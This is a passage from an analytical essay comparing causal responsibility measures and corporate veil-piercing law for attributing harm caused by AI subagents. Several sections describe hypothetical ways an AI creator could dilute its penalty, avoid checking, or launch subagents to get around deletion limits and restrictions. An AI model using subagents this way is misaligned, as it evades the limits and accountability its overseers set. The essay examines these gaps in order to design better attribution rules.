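One example uses a simulator in which an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override them. In one failed treatment, the patient would have had an estimated 82% chance of a successful outcome if the clinician had overridden the AI at the tenth step. About 46% of the override's effect would have come through the later actions of the AI and the clinician, and about 54% through the patient's condition.

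To split the first part among individual agents, they replay events for every possible group $S$ of agents. The members of $S$ behave as they would have after $a'$, and everyone else behaves as they really did. Write $v(S)$ for the resulting change in the outcome. With $n$ agents, agent $j$ receives the Shapley value

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

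The Shapley value of agent $j$ is the average amount that $j$ adds when the agents join the group one at a time, taken over every possible order. Shapley values always add up to the total effect, and agents that contribute equally receive equal values. Measuring each agent's effect alone doesn't work, because the separate effects need not add up to the total. Across 8,728 alternative actions in a sepsis simulator, the discrepancy was as large as 95%.

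The method produces an awkward result for an agent that only gives instructions. In a second experiment, a language model directed two simulated robots as they delivered objects. When the researchers forced one robot to pick up the wrong object, the language model changed its instructions. It still received a score of zero, because its instructions affected nothing unless a robot acted.

In the cloud case, an investigator could ask how the effect of the manager's request passed through the AI systems. Changing only the fourth system's behaviour would save the accounts, but changing only the first system's instructions would not if the fourth still acted as it did. The fourth system therefore receives the whole share that passes through agents, and the first receives none.

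The investigator can avoid this by changing the launch instead of the manager's request. The loss then appears as an effect of the creator's action, and the Shapley values show which subagents that effect passed through. A subagent's score of 100% doesn't clear the creator, because the score is a share of the creator's effect.

### The dilution example

An investigator could also include the creator when dividing up responsibility. Suppose that $v(S)$ is 1 if the members of $S$ would have been enough to bring about the outcome, and 0 otherwise. If the outcome needs the creator and all $n$ subagents, it happens only when the last of them joins. Each of the $n+1$ participants is equally likely to be last, so the creator's share is

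$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With three subagents, as in the loss of the three copies, the creator's share is 25%. With nine it is 10%, and with ninety-nine it is 1%.

If the outcome needs the creator and any one subagent, the creator completes the group unless it joins first. Its share is therefore

$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

or 90% with nine subagents and 99% with ninety-nine. More generally, if the outcome needs the creator and at least $m$ of the $n$ subagents, the creator's share is $(n-m+1)/(n+1)$. The creator of the eleven voters, at least six of whom had to vote for Mr B, receives 50%.

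The table compares these shares with Chockler and Halpern's degrees, calculated on the assumption that the investigator may change only the subagents' actions when testing a subagent.

| What the outcome needs besides the creator | Creator's degree | Each subagent's degree | Creator's Shapley share | Each subagent's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of nine subagents | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
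| Any one of nine subagents | 1 | 1/9 | 90% | 1.1% |
| At least six of eleven voters | 1 | 1/6 | 50% | 4.5% |

A creator penalized in proportion to its Shapley share could reduce its penalty by dividing the job into steps that are all necessary, however trivial. A subagent that only has to type "approved" before a deletion goes ahead is as necessary as the creator, so it receives an equal share. If the penalty for the whole loss is 100, a creator with nine such subagents bears 10 and the subagents bear the other 90. The subagents' penalties don't affect the creator unless its reward depends on their rewards.

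The Shapley value also averages over impossible orders, since a subagent can't join before its creator has launched it. Restricting the average to orders in which the creator comes first is worse, because the creator then never completes the group and its share is zero in every row of the table.

### Treating the creator and its subagents as one

Dilution disappears if the investigator treats the creator and its subagents as a single participant, or bloc. The bloc was enough to cause the outcome, so its share is 100% however many subagents it contains. This also closes the gap in the rule about repeated attempts, because the standby subagent's action counts as the creator's own.

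Forming a bloc also changes the shares of people outside it. Suppose the loss in the cloud case required the creator, nine subagents and the customer's decision to keep only one copy. If all eleven are counted separately, each has a share of about 9%. If the creator and its subagents form a bloc, there are only two participants, so the creator's share and the customer's both rise to 50%.

Someone therefore has to decide who belongs to the bloc before applying the Shapley formula, which takes the list of participants as given. The fourth system in the cloud case clearly belongs. It is less clear whether to include a human contractor the first system hired, an outside firm's agent that was already running when the first system gave it a task, or a subagent that no longer takes orders. Courts face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat affiliated companies as one enterprise.

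The law can also hold a party liable for all of the damage when it bears only part of the responsibility. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and that either rock alone would have broken it. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But under joint and several liability, a standard principle of American tort law, the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. A subagent has no assets, so it could never pay its share. Under this rule, dividing a job among subagents would not reduce what the injured party could recover from a person or company answerable for the creator.

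### What the measures cost to compute

Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large model. Computing degrees of responsibility is generally harder. Calculating exact Shapley values requires the value of every possible group of agents, or 1,024 groups for a creator with nine subagents and more than $10^{30}$ for a creator with ninety-nine. Sampling can approximate them with far fewer evaluations. But each evaluation may require running the agents again, and in the robot experiment, the language model accounted for more than 90% of the time needed to simulate one alternative course of events.

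Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, reduced the computation needed to find degrees of responsibility by focusing the search on promising combinations of changes. In a ten-card version of the game Euchre, an exhaustive search of one game could take more than 10 billion simulated steps, while their method found the exact answer in at most 420,000.

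These figures apply when the investigator knows the context, including every chance event. When the researchers had to infer the context from the record of play, some of the degrees were wrong even with enough computing power to solve each reconstructed game exactly. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so an investigator with only a log of the subagents' actions would face the same problem.

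### Foresight and purpose

A creator can have a degree of responsibility of 1 for something it had no reason to expect. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent considered possible before it acted. If it gave situation $i$ the probability $p_i$, and its action would have had a degree of responsibility $r_i$ in that situation, its blame is

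$$\sum_i p_i r_i.$$

In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle contains a live bullet. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks the live bullet is equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the first system in the cloud case thought there was a 2% chance that its launch would destroy the only copy of some data. Its degree of blame is then 0.02. If it had checked the backup records, it would have known the deletion was coming, and its blame would be close to 1. Measuring blame by what a creator actually believed therefore gives the creator a reason not to check. Chockler and Halpern note that legal blame may depend on what a person should have known, but their formula doesn't determine what that is.

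Subagents make the problem harder because their behaviour can be difficult to predict. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician in the sepsis example might bear only 73.5% of the blame, because a clinician could predict the patient's response but not the AI's. That seems fair to someone working with an unfamiliar AI. But a creator given the same discount could lower its blame by building subagents it couldn't predict.

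None of these measures accounts for purpose. Suppose two systems launch the same subagent with the same thirty-day rule, and both think there is a 2% chance of destroying the only copy of some data. One wants to reduce the cloud bill, and the other hopes the customer's accounts will disappear. If the accounts are lost, both systems have the same degree of responsibility, Shapley share and degree of blame. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions, noting that including them would require a more detailed model of motives and preferences.

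## Veil piercing and alter ego: control used to do wrong

The causal measures can give the same score to a creator that wants a lower cloud bill and one that wants the customer's accounts destroyed. Courts consider this difference in purpose when they decide whether to pierce the corporate veil. Under American law, an owner who completely controls a company generally doesn't owe its debts unless the owner used that control to do something wrong.

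Veil piercing is a way of collecting a debt, not a separate ground for suing. McPherson and Raja (2010) note in *Corporate Justice* that a creditor generally has to win against the company first and then fail to collect. The question of whether someone behind the company should pay arises only then.

### The three elements of Lowendahl

Grace Lowendahl had a judgment for $211,782.56 against L. Van Bokkelen, Inc., which had taken over a family business in November 1929 through a transfer that defrauded her. The company never paid and went bankrupt in 1931. Lowendahl then sued the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad and one of its subsidiaries, arguing that they had used the company as a dummy.

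New York's intermediate appeal court, the Appellate Division, rejected the claim in 1936 and held that such a plaintiff must prove domination, wrong and loss. Lawyers call this the instrumentality test.

To show domination, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant controlled the company's finances, policy and business practice so completely that the company had no separate mind, will or existence. Owning all the shares is not enough. The defendant must also have dominated the company in the transaction at issue, at the time it took place. For example, showing that an owner dictated the company's prices last year does not by itself prove that the owner dominated its sale of assets this year.

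The defendant must have used that control to commit a fraud or other wrong, to break a legal duty, or to do something dishonest and unjust that violated the plaintiff's rights. Finally, the control and the wrong must have caused the plaintiff's loss. Using a company to cheat the tax authorities does not make its owner liable to a pedestrian hit by the company's van.

In *Lowendahl v. Baltimore & Ohio R.R.* (1936), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, agreed that Lowendahl should lose. It did not doubt that the railroad and its subsidiary had helped to set up the company, hidden their stake from competitors and strongly influenced its policy. But Walter Van Bokkelen, who had run the old business, owned 49% of the voting shares and had a five-year contract giving him full management of the new one. One director testified to exercising independent judgment and taking no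 instructions. There was also no evidence that the railroad's officers knew of Lowendahl's claim at the time of the transfer, or that they used the company to defraud creditors. Without such evidence, the claim would have failed even if the railroad had dominated the company.

The requirement of domination at the time of the transaction is hard to apply to subagents. The creator in Armstrong's grid has no run-time control when its subagent acts, so on one reading it does not dominate the subagent. On another reading it does, because a machine that can only carry out its creator's program has no will of its own. A formal test of control has to choose between these readings. Courts have had little reason to do so, because a company acts through people, and its founding documents can't settle in advance everything those people will do.

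### Ohio's narrower wrong

Ohio uses nearly the same three elements but accepts fewer kinds of wrong. A 1936 decision, *North v. Higbee*, required proof that a parent company had formed its subsidiary in order to commit fraud and had then used it to defraud the plaintiff. In *Belvedere Condominium Unit Owners' Ass'n v. R.E. Roark Companies, Inc.* (1993), the Ohio Supreme Court dropped the requirement about formation as too strict. An owner who sets up a company honestly and misuses it later can therefore be liable. By analogy, a creator's purpose in building a subagent would matter less than its purpose in later using the subagent.

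*Belvedere* took its test from a federal decision that covered any "fraud or wrong or other dishonest or unjust act", but shortened that phrase to "fraud or an illegal act". At least five of Ohio's appellate districts continued to pierce the corporate veil for acts that were merely unjust, while another refused.

The conflict came to a head in a case about a hearing implant. Kimberly Dombroski was deaf in both ears and already had an implant in the left. Her insurer refused to pay for a second because it considered implants in both ears still investigational. She sued the insurer and its sole shareholder, WellPoint, which she alleged had dictated the medical policy behind the refusal. In *Dombroski v. Wellpoint, Inc.* (2007), the Ohio Court of Appeals let the claim against WellPoint proceed, holding that handling an insurance claim in bad faith was unjust enough.

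The Ohio Supreme Court, in *Dombroski v. WellPoint, Inc.* (2008), reversed that decision. At this stage of the case it had to assume that WellPoint controlled the insurer completely, so only the wrong was in dispute. It reasoned that nearly every lawsuit alleges something unjust, and that a small group of shareholders controls every closely held company by definition. If injustice were enough, plaintiffs could pierce the veil of virtually every such company they sued. The court did widen the test slightly, to cover "a similarly unlawful act", but held that an insurer's bad faith was an ordinary tort and did not qualify. (A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as negligence.)

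Dombroski's claim might have met the wrongdoing requirement in New York, where breaking a legal duty can be enough. It failed in Ohio even though she alleged that WellPoint had made the policy that harmed her. Justice Pfeifer objected in dissent that the new phrase lengthened the test without clarifying it. The phrase does leave judges to decide how closely an act must resemble fraud or illegality. The Ohio Court of Appeals (2023) was still using it when it refused to hold a business owner personally liable because the evidence showed no such act.

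### Alter ego

Courts in California and many other states instead use a two-part test, which the California Supreme Court stated in *Automotriz del Golfo de California v. Resnick* (1957). The company and its owner must have such unity of interest and ownership that their separate personalities no longer exist, and treating the acts as the company's alone must lead to an inequitable result.

Judges usually look for the same signs of unity between a company and its owner. The owner may have commingled funds, for example by paying household bills from the company's account. The company may have ignored formalities such as board meetings and minutes. It may share officers, offices and employees with its owner or another of the owner's companies. It may be undercapitalized, meaning it never had enough money to cover the debts its business was likely to produce.

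Unity and domination can each exist without the other. An owner who takes cash from the till every week but leaves all decisions to a manager has mixed the company's affairs with their own without dominating it. A parent company that dictates its subsidiary's every decision dominates it, even if the parent keeps careful separate accounts and mixes few funds.

The two tests also differ on what has to be wrong. Under the instrumentality test, the owner must have used control to commit a wrong that caused the loss. Under the alter-ego test, an unjust result is enough, even if the plaintiff can't trace it to a particular misuse of control. Suppose an owner has been draining money from a delivery company for years when one of its drivers carelessly injures a pedestrian. Under the alter-ego test, the pedestrian can argue that letting the owner keep the money would be unjust. The owner's control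 had nothing to do with the crash, so to win under the instrumentality test, the pedestrian would have to show that draining the company was itself a wrong and that it caused the loss.

An unpaid debt alone is generally not enough injustice to justify piercing the veil. In *Sea-Land Services v. Pepper Source* (1991), a federal appeals court applying Illinois law pointed out that every plaintiff who tries to pierce the veil has an unpaid judgment, so the injustice requirement would be meaningless if an unpaid judgment satisfied it.

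| Test | Relationship between owner and company | What has to be wrong | Link to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality (*Lowendahl*) | Complete domination of the transaction | Fraud, breach of a legal duty, or a dishonest and unjust act | Control and wrong caused the loss |
| Ohio since 2008 | Control so complete that the company has no separate mind | Fraud, an illegal act or a similarly unlawful act | Loss resulted from control and wrong |
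| Alter ego (California) | Unity of interest and ownership | An inequitable result | No separate element |

Judges do not consistently distinguish "alter ego", "instrumentality" and "veil piercing". In *Belvedere*, the Ohio Supreme Court treated the alter-ego doctrine and piercing as one question. In *Minno v. Pro-Fab, Inc.* (2009), the same court used "alter ego" for the control element alone and held that a plaintiff can't pierce one company's veil to reach its sister company. A New York court, in *Allen v. Oberdorfer Foundries, Inc.*, defined "alter egos" by quoting the Appellate Division's opinion in *Lowendahl*, the source of the instrumentality test. McPherson and Raja conclude that "alter ego" means little more than that a court thinks piercing is proper. Judge Benjamin Cardozo had complained in 1926 that the law of parent and subsidiary companies was lost in "the mists of metaphor".

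### Control that nobody exercises

A company's sole shareholder can usually replace the directors and so control any decision. In *W. H. Garrett v. Southern Railway Company* (1960), the Sixth Circuit distinguished having this power from using it. Garrett moulded wheels at Lenoir Car Works in Tennessee and claimed to have developed silicosis, a lung disease, from dust in the foundry. Southern Railway owned all of Lenoir's stock. Garrett argued that Lenoir was the railway's alter ego, which made the railway his employer under a federal law protecting railway workers.

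The court found that Southern did not dictate Lenoir's management. A manager named Henry Marius ran the works, set its prices and negotiated with its unions. Lenoir had its own local lawyers, paid local taxes and sold much of its output to other customers. Quoting an earlier decision, the court said that "mere potential control" had never been the determining factor, and that a plaintiff must show the exercise of undue domination.

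Under *Garrett*, a creator that could redirect its subagent but left it alone would not have dominated it. Attainable utility preservation, by contrast, penalizes a creator for orders it could give, whether or not it gives them. A designer trying to prevent harm has reason to count unused power, but a court examines how a loss came about, and unused power may have played no part in it.

A rule based on exercised control can also discourage supervision. Rands, in *Domination of a Subsidiary by a Parent* (1999), objects that close supervision of a subsidiary can count against the parent company, and proposes that courts stop treating control as a reason to pierce the veil. Rands draws on the bankruptcy scholar Jonathan Landers, who argued that requiring a subsidiary to have a separate will ignores how corporate groups work. The parent's managers run the whole group for its total profit, and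 it is naive to expect them to stay silent when they disagree with a subsidiary's managers.

Creators would face the same incentive if control alone triggered liability. A creator that checks each deletion before its subagent carries it out exercises far more control than one that launches the subagent and never checks on it, so the careless creator would be better off. Also requiring that control be used to do wrong reduces this problem, because checking deletions is not a misuse of control. It doesn't remove the problem, because a creator that never checks on its subagent may escape liability for lack of domination even when its purpose was bad.

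### What the parent does itself

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court distinguished a parent company's liability for its subsidiary's acts from its liability for its own acts. The federal government wanted a parent company to help pay to clean up a polluted chemical plant in Michigan that its subsidiary had owned. The relevant statute made anyone who had operated such a facility liable.

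The Court held that controlling the subsidiary would make the parent liable only if there were grounds to pierce the veil. But the parent would be liable without piercing if it had operated the plant itself, which meant managing or directing work related to pollution, such as waste disposal or compliance with environmental rules.

The Court also had to decide whose acts counted as the parent's. The same people often hold posts in both companies, and courts presume that they are acting for the subsidiary when they do its work. Normal oversight, such as monitoring results, approving budgets and setting general policies, does not make the parent an operator. But one manager who worked only for the parent had played a conspicuous part in dealing with the plant's toxic risks, so the Court sent the case back to the lower courts to examine that manager's role.

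McPherson and Raja report that the Illinois Supreme Court adopted a related rule for workplace injuries in *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007). The court held that a parent company may be liable for foreseeable injuries if it specifically directs an activity, or if it requires an overall course of action and authorizes how the subsidiary will carry out the particular activities involved.

An attribution rule for AI systems could use the same distinction. In the cloud case, the thirty-day instruction to the fourth system was the first system's own act, and it specified both the activity and the manner. A rule modelled on *Forsythe* could attribute foreseeable deletions to the first system without a finding that it dominated the fourth or meant harm. If the first system had only told the fourth to reduce waste, its role would look more like setting a general policy.

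A creator that has given up run-time control can also be directly liable, because giving the instruction was the creator's own act. The rule would still need a way to determine which losses were foreseeable.

### Evading an existing obligation

English courts pierce the veil much less often. The leading case, *Prest v. Petrodel Resources* (2013), arose from a divorce. Michael Prest controlled several companies that owned residential properties, and the court had to decide whether it could order the companies to transfer the properties to Yasmin Prest.

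In the leading judgment, Lord Sumption distinguished concealment from evasion. If someone uses a company to hide who really owns or did something, a court can look behind the company to find the facts without piercing the veil. Evasion occurs when a person deliberately evades an existing legal obligation or restriction, or frustrates its enforcement, by interposing a company they control. A court may disregard the company's separateness only in cases of evasion, and only to take away the advantage gained.

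Two older cases illustrate evasion. In *Gilford Motor Co v. Horne* (1933), a former managing director who had promised not to solicit the firm's customers set up a company to do it, and the court restrained both him and the company. In *Jones v. Lipman* (1962), a man agreed to sell his house but then transferred it to a company he controlled, and the court ordered both him and the company to complete the sale.

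Michael Prest had not evaded an obligation in this way, because the companies had acquired the properties long before the marriage broke down, so the Supreme Court refused to pierce the veil. Yasmin Prest still received the properties, because the Court found that the companies had held them on trust for Michael Prest all along. Some of the other judges doubted that every future case would fit into Lord Sumption's two categories.

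The timing of the obligation matters because reducing future liability is a normal reason to form a company. Macey and Mitts (2014), in *Finding Order in the Morass*, quote a New York decision under which people may incorporate "for the very purpose of escaping personal liability". The teaching text *Limited Liability* (2024), from Open Casebook, gives the example of a bicycle firm that puts its dangerous rocket-powered bicycles into a separate company so that a catastrophe in that company would not destroy the rest of the business.

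An AI system that is barred from deleting customer data but launches a subagent to delete it resembles the managing director in *Gilford*, because it uses the subagent to get around a restriction that already applied. The English principle would not cover the first system in the cloud case, which wasn't trying to evade anything. A rule limited to deliberate evasion would therefore miss most careless creators, though it would catch those that built subagents to escape a penalty.

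### How often courts pierce

Robert Thompson published the first large statistical study of American veil-piercing decisions in 1991. According to *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (2015), a later study that largely followed the same method, courts pierced the veil in 636 of Thompson's 1,583 cases, or 40.2%. All 636 involved closely held companies. Courts pierced in about half the cases against companies with a single individual shareholder and in none of the nine against companies with public shareholders.

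The rate was lower in later decades. Lee Hodge and Andrew Sachs found 35.5% for 1986 to 1995, and McPherson and Raja found 27.1% for 1996 to 2005. McPherson and Raja could not tell whether the rate was still falling, but *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* found a higher rate, 35.4%, for 2006 to 2014. Across the 662 cases in these three samples, the rate was 32.5%.

These figures do not measure how likely a court is to pierce the veil of a typical company. The samples contain only decisions that appeared in a legal database, and parties settle or abandon many disputes before any court decides them. The later studies also left out cases in which a court refused to dismiss a claim but postponed the veil-piercing question.

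Thompson found that courts pierced the veil more often in contract cases (42.0%) than in tort cases (31.0%). In the combined later samples, the rates were 31.2% for contract and 21.0% for tort. Most scholars had expected piercing to be more common in tort, because limited liability is hardest to justify when the claimants never chose to deal with the company.

The evidence on whether courts pierce the veil more often in tort or contract cases is mixed. Hodge and Sachs found more piercing in tort, as did Peter Oh in a 2010 study of cases going back to 1658. Oh put fraud claims in a separate category because they can count as either contract or tort and may distort the comparison. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* gives Oh's rates for one comparison as 52.9% in tort and 45.9% in contract. The combined later samples contain only 100 tort cases, so their tort rate of 21.0% is imprecise.

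The wording of a state's test may matter less than it appears to. Ohio defines the wrong narrowly, which should make piercing rare, but *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* reports that courts applying Ohio law pierced in 17 of 30 cases (57%), compared with 33% of cases under New York law. Thirty cases are too few to establish much, and many came before *Dombroski* or even *Belvedere*. A narrow test may also lead plaintiffs to bring only their strongest cases.

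### What the factors predict

Researchers have also recorded which factors courts said were present, and how often those courts pierced the veil. The table gives the combined results from *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* for 1986 to 2014.

| What the court said it found | Cases | Pierced |
|---|---|---|
| Alter ego | 114 | 98% |
| Fraud (recorded for 2006–2014 only) | 41 | 98% |
| Misrepresentation | 62 | 90% |
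| Intertwined funds or affairs | 130 | 90% |
| Undercapitalization | 99 | 88% |
| Ignored formalities | 106 | 78% |
| Domination and control | 148 | 73% |
| Shared officers, offices or business | 344 | 55% |

Some of this fits the legal tests. If domination without a wrong is not enough, courts should sometimes find domination and still refuse to pierce, as they did in 40 cases. The researchers also defined domination loosely, counting cases in which the shareholder only owned all the stock or had guaranteed the company's debts. Under *Garrett*, sole ownership would not amount to domination.

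The high piercing rate in opinions that use the phrase "alter ego" is almost no help in predicting whether a court will pierce, because judges use the phrase to announce that they are piercing.

The more factual entries have a similar problem. Judges decide which facts to mention, so a factor can appear to predict piercing without affecting it. The true figures are unknown, but suppose that exactly half of the 662 companies were undercapitalized and that this made no difference to the results. About 108 of the 215 companies whose veils were pierced would then have been undercapitalized, along with about 224 of the other 447. If judges mentioned undercapitalization in 87 of those 108 opinions, where it supported the decision, and in only 12 of the 224, where it didn't, the table would still show piercing in 87 of the 99 cases that mentioned it, or 88%.

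Facts that don't depend on the judge's reasoning are safer to use. After 1985, corporate plaintiffs succeeded in 40.0% of cases, individual plaintiffs in 21.8%, and government plaintiffs in 52.7%. Even these differences may partly reflect which plaintiffs chose to sue.

### Three reasons behind the list

Macey and Mitts argue that the usual factors are only proxies for three reasons that judges seldom state. The first is to make a statute achieve its purpose, as when an owner would otherwise use a company to get around the rules of a benefit scheme. The second is to deal with shareholders who obtain credit by misrepresentation, for example by leading a lender to think they will pay the debt personally, even if their conduct falls short of legal fraud. The third is to protect the orderly division of an insolvent company's assets, which shareholders can disrupt by moving the assets to themselves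 or to favoured creditors.

Misrepresentation would help explain why some studies find that courts pierce the veil more often in contract cases than in tort cases. A lender, unlike a pedestrian hit by the company's van, may have relied on what the owner said.

To test their account, Macey and Mitts classified a random sample of opinions and used machine learning to extend the analysis to 9,380 federal and state opinions. Their three reasons predicted the outcomes better than the doctrines that courts cite. Undercapitalization was a particularly poor predictor, and they found no case where a court pierced the veil for undercapitalization alone. They note that this makes sense because legislatures generally let people form companies with very little money.

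This is compatible with the 88% in the table. Courts often mention undercapitalization when they pierce the veil, but another factor is always present, such as an owner who took money out of the company or lied about who would pay.

Their claim that all piercing cases fit the three reasons deserves some caution, because the categories are broad. Almost any sympathetic claim under a statute could count as serving the statute's purpose. Their software also worked from the text of opinions, which judges wrote after they had decided, so its results may reflect how judges justify piercing as well as what leads them to do it.

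### Turning the list into a program

Scoring the alter-ego factors, with a point for each one present and liability above some threshold, would not separate harmful AI subagents from harmless ones. In the cloud case, the subagent that reads invoices has no money of its own, keeps no minutes, runs on the creator's account and does only what the creator tells it. The same is true of the subagent that deletes machines, so both would get the maximum score even though the invoice reader is harmless.

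Courts already face a milder version of this problem with small businesses. A company with one or two owners is usually under their control, informal and short of capital, whether or not anyone has misused it, so these traits do little to identify misuse. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* cites a New Jersey decision that gave less weight to domination and formalities for limited liability companies, a newer and simpler form of business, and a New York bankruptcy court that put less emphasis on formalities because the law requires fewer of them.

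The list is also inconsistent. Macey and Mitts point out that some courts cite a failure to pay dividends as a reason to pierce and others cite the payment of dividends, so a program that counted both factors would give every company at least one point toward piercing.

Adding up points also misrepresents the law. As the Ohio Court of Appeals explained in *Dombroski*, a judge may treat undercapitalization and ignored formalities as evidence of the elements, but the plaintiff doesn't have to prove either one. Under the instrumentality test, a plaintiff who shows no wrong loses, however strong the evidence of domination. A program should therefore require control, wrong and loss separately, and use each fact only as evidence for the element it bears on. It should leave out labels such as "alter ego" and "instrumentality", because a judge applies them only after reaching a conclusion.

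Shared credentials may help to show that a creator controlled its subagent, but they are weak evidence that it used that control to do wrong. Macey and Mitts's reasons suggest better evidence. An investigator could check whether the creator misled someone about who would be responsible for the work, or moved assets out of reach of people with claims on them. The concern for a statute's purpose has a close parallel in side-effect penalties. If a creator can avoid the penalty just by having a subagent act, the designer has a reason to disregard the separation between creator and subagent, even if the creator has carefully kept their accounts apart.

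## Enterprise liability: treating several entities as one

Under enterprise liability, a court can treat affiliated companies that operate as one business as a single debtor, so someone injured by one company can collect from the others. This matters when an owner runs one business through ten companies but keeps careful accounts and never misleads a creditor. Veil piercing usually fails against such an owner because the plaintiff can't show that anyone misused a company.

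The American corporate lawyer Adolf Berle set out the idea in *The Theory of Enterprise Entity* (1947). He argued that a company's legal personality comes from the business underneath it, and that courts should attach liability to that business where the paperwork did not match it. He thought judges were already doing this in cases that seemed unrelated, such as when they treated a firm as a company despite a defect in its incorporation.

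The court therefore asks whether the companies are one business, rather than whether the owner misused one of them. A plaintiff can show that they are one business with evidence about who employs the staff, who buys the supplies and whose bank account pays for them, without proving a motive. The remedy is also narrower, because enterprise liability reaches only the property of the business, whereas piercing the veil exposes an owner's personal property.

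One argument for enterprise liability is that the usual reasons for limited liability apply poorly within a group of companies. One reason Open Casebook gives is that shareholders neither know about nor control what the company does, so it is hard to see why they should be culpable. That is true of someone with ten shares in a car manufacturer, but not of a parent company that chooses its subsidiary's managers. *Pertuis v. Front Roe Restaurants, Inc*, Patterson's commentary on a South Carolina case, also quotes the argument that a wholly owned subsidiary has no passive investors to protect and that its parent can spread risks by itself. However, a lender to one company in a group may have relied on that company's assets being safe from the debts of the rest.

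### Ten taxi companies

A taxi ran down John Walkovszky in New York City and severely injured him. It belonged to Seon Cab Corporation, allegedly one of ten companies in which William Carlton held shares. Each company had two cabs and apparently carried only the legal minimum of $10,000 in liability insurance on each cab. Walkovszky sued Carlton and all ten companies, alleging that the companies shared financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages.

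In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, New York's highest court rejected the claim against Carlton by five votes to two, though it let Walkovszky amend the complaint. Judge Fuld (1966) distinguished two arguments that Walkovszky had mixed together. A plaintiff can argue that a company is a fragment of a larger combine that actually conducts the business, which would make the combine liable, or that the company is a dummy through which a shareholder does business personally, which would make the shareholder liable. Walkovszky had described a combine but sought to hold Carlton personally liable.

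Suppose the injury cost $100,000 and each company had $5,000 that a creditor could seize. Walkovszky could collect at most $15,000 from Seon, with $10,000 coming from the cab's insurance and $5,000 from the company itself. Treating the ten companies as one would add $45,000 from the other nine, for a total of $60,000. Carlton would owe the remaining $40,000 only if the court pierced the veil.

The real companies may have had much less. Judge Keating, dissenting, noted that their only assets were the cabs, which were apparently mortgaged, and that creditors could not seize the valuable medallions that licensed the cabs. If an owner takes the money out of every company in a group, combining them produces little. Keating would have held a shareholder who takes part in the business personally liable if the company had too little capital for liabilities that were certain to arise. Fuld replied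 that thousands of drivers each owned a single cab through a company with the same minimum insurance. He reasoned that an arrangement lawful for one cab did not become fraud when someone repeated it for ten, and that the legislature should raise the minimum if it was too low.

Fuld did accept that courts could treat separate companies as one on the right facts. In an earlier case, a company called Terminal serviced, repaired and dispatched a fleet of taxis that carried its name. Other companies owned the taxis. Terminal held no shares in those companies, but largely the same people owned Terminal and those companies. The court held Terminal liable for an accident because the taxis were part of its business.

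An AI system can split up its work in a similar way. Suppose a firm allows each AI agent to delete at most ten machines a day. A creator that launches eight subagents can use them to delete eighty machines a day without any of them breaking the limit. A rule modelled on Berle's theory would apply the limit to the whole group, whatever the creator's reason for launching the subagents.

Such a rule would also handle harmless subagents better than a score based on alter-ego factors, which can't distinguish the invoice reader in the cloud case from the subagent that deletes machines. If the rule treats the group as one entity, the invoice reader is part of it but adds nothing to the total harm.

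The theory is less useful for compensation. The taxi companies owned taxis, but treating four subagents without assets as one enterprise gives a claimant nothing more to collect. The claimant gains only if the enterprise also includes a person or company that can pay.

### Up to the owner and down to the sister

In *Mortimer v. McCool* (2021), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court adopted a narrow form of enterprise liability. A restaurant had served alcohol to a visibly drunk driver, who then severely injured Ryan Mortimer in a crash. Mortimer won a multimillion-dollar judgment against the company that held the restaurant's liquor licence and other defendants. That company had few other assets, so Mortimer tried to collect from a sister company that owned the building.

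The trial court considered five factors from an earlier Pennsylvania case, *Miners v. Alpine Equipment* (1998):

- whether the same people owned both companies
- whether the companies were under unified control
- whether their business functions were similar or supplementary
- whether the creditor was involuntary, as an accident victim is
- whether the company that owed the money was insolvent

The Supreme Court thought these factors compatible with a restrained approach but did not adopt them as the test. It used a two-part test much like California's alter-ego test, which requires unity of interest and ownership and a showing that keeping the companies separate would sanction fraud or promote injustice. Priselac (2022) argues in *Revisiting 'Mortimer v. McCool'* that the court still left no clear standard for applying the theory to sister companies.

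Mortimer lost because the two companies had overlapping but not identical owners, and the evidence did not show that anyone had abused the corporate form. The court said that spreading related businesses across several companies to limit liability is not, by itself, a reason to treat those companies as one.

The court also specified that liability must run up from the debtor company to the common owner, and then down from the owner to the sister company. The upward step is ordinary veil piercing. The downward step is reverse piercing, which makes a company pay its owner's debt. Pennsylvania's highest court had not expressly recognized reverse piercing before.

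Reverse piercing can hurt people who had nothing to do with the original wrong. Suppose the common owner holds 70% of the sister company and an outsider holds 30%. Taking $1 million from the sister company costs the outsider $300,000. The court therefore ruled out enterprise liability where it would prejudice innocent parties.

This route brings back much of what Berle's theory was meant to avoid. Fuld described a combine that could be liable even if its shareholder was not. In Pennsylvania, the plaintiff must justify reaching the owner before reaching the sister company, so the owner's conduct matters again.

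Courts were cautious in the early decisions after *Mortimer*. Priselac describes two related cases in which a Pennsylvania appeal court refused to treat companies as one entity, even though they had ignored formalities and shared officers and retirement plans. The plaintiffs had not shown "truly egregious conduct". In a third case, a federal court let an enterprise claim survive a motion to dismiss. Priselac suggests that sister companies may now find it harder to end such claims early, even if they usually win later.

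The Pennsylvania approach suits subagents fairly well, because their creator connects them. In the cloud case, a rule could attribute the deletion up to the first system but not down to the invoice reader. Attributing it to the invoice reader would raise no money and would give the invoice reader a reason to interfere with the other subagents, much as Turner's clingy agents interfere with people.

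### Courts that refuse or restrict the theory

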